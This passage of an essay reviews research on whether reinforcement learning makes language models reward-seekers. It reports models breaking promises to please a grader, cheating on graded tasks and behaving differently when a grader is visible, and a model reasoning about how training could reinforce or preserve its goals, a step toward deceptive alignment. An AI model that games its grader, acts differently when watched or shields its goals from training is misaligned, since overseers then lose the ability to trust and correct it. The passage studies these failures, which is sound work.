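*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed.

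They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

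Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

R is how often the model uses style f, and logit R is the log odds of that rate. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please every time.

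They then used it on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over users or developers grew during the run, though the trend varied between tests. Preferences between other parties changed much less.

In another test, a model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. Δ is therefore about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

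This evidence is much more relevant to goals than to internal search. The late version changed its behaviour to suit a new belief about what was rewarded, as a maze-search program changes its route when the exit moves. A library of motifs would need new motifs to do this. However, a single flexible rule, "work out what is graded and do that", could produce the same result without the model comparing plans. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Only the second kind fits the usual account of deceptive alignment.

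Some evidence from inside a model also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Nobody has found a representation of winning in Leela that affects its behaviour in a similar way.

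It isn't clear how widespread reward-seeking is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Olmo 3's training may differ from the original model's in ways that matter, such as its amount or variety. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of several motivations that could score very well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

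Reward-seeking may also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks too, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. That looks a lot like Barnett's switch statement, with one set of behaviour for graded tasks and another for everything else. A model like this could be dangerous on graded tasks and harmless elsewhere, without having one goal that explains both.

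### Reasoning about its own training

Deceptive alignment requires a model to consider how training will change it. Leela can't do this, but the language model GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series as GLM-5.1, sometimes does. Højmark and Newman (2026) discovered this by accident while reading the model's written reasoning, and reported it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In tests that didn't mention training, the model occasionally reasoned that its actions might be used to train future models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced and so become more likely later.

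They call this update-aware reasoning. It at least partly meets two of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues proposed for deceptive alignment, because the model thinks about what training selects for and cares about behaviour beyond the present task. The finding doesn't cover the remaining condition, that the model expects the threat of modification to end. In the examples, GLM-5.3 also seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

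The finding is about goals and deception, not about search inside a forward pass, since all of the relevant reasoning was in writing. It still weakens the reassuring argument that a network full of heuristics can't manage the long chain of thought that deception requires. That argument applies only to what a network can do in one pass, and GLM-5.3 could use as many passes as the reasoning required.

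Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reward-seeking and other reasoning about tests and training. OpenAI has observed elaborate reasoning of that kind late in reinforcement learning, sometimes so convoluted that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in a test. Models that could reason about training also sometimes drew wrong conclusions, such as correctly recognising a safety test but deciding that it rewarded following every instruction.

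### Failures with no consistent aim

Such confusion fits a different view of how capable AI systems will fail. In early 2026 a group including researchers at Anthropic asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into a consistent part, the bias, and a part that changes between attempts, the variance. Their measure is

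incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its errors scatter around the right answer. Across the tasks and models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others, particularly on hard tasks.

The group also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The larger ones had learned the right objective but didn't pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

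This is some of the best evidence that language models still behave like collections of competing heuristics. It also bears directly on the risk argument, because a long takeover plan would require the kind of persistence that these models lacked. But incoherence measures variation in results, which can be wide even when the goal stays the same. An agent whose goal is always to pass its tests might cheat in one attempt, succeed honestly in another and break the program in a third. KataGo's mistake with rings, by contrast, is highly consistent but serves no goal.

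The incoherence measure is also a proportion, variance divided by total error, so a model can become more incoherent while becoming more reliable. If its squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05, its incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, although its total error falls by three quarters.

Repeated attempts would tend to remove the incoherent part of the error. If a system averages k independent answers, the variance falls to 1/k and the bias stays the same. A search that tests its options can discard many random errors in a similar way, as Leela's engine does with most of its network's oversights. Errors that every attempt shares remain, including any consistent pull toward the wrong goal. This protection is weaker when an action can't be undone, such as deleting the wrong database, because the agent can't average over repeated attempts.
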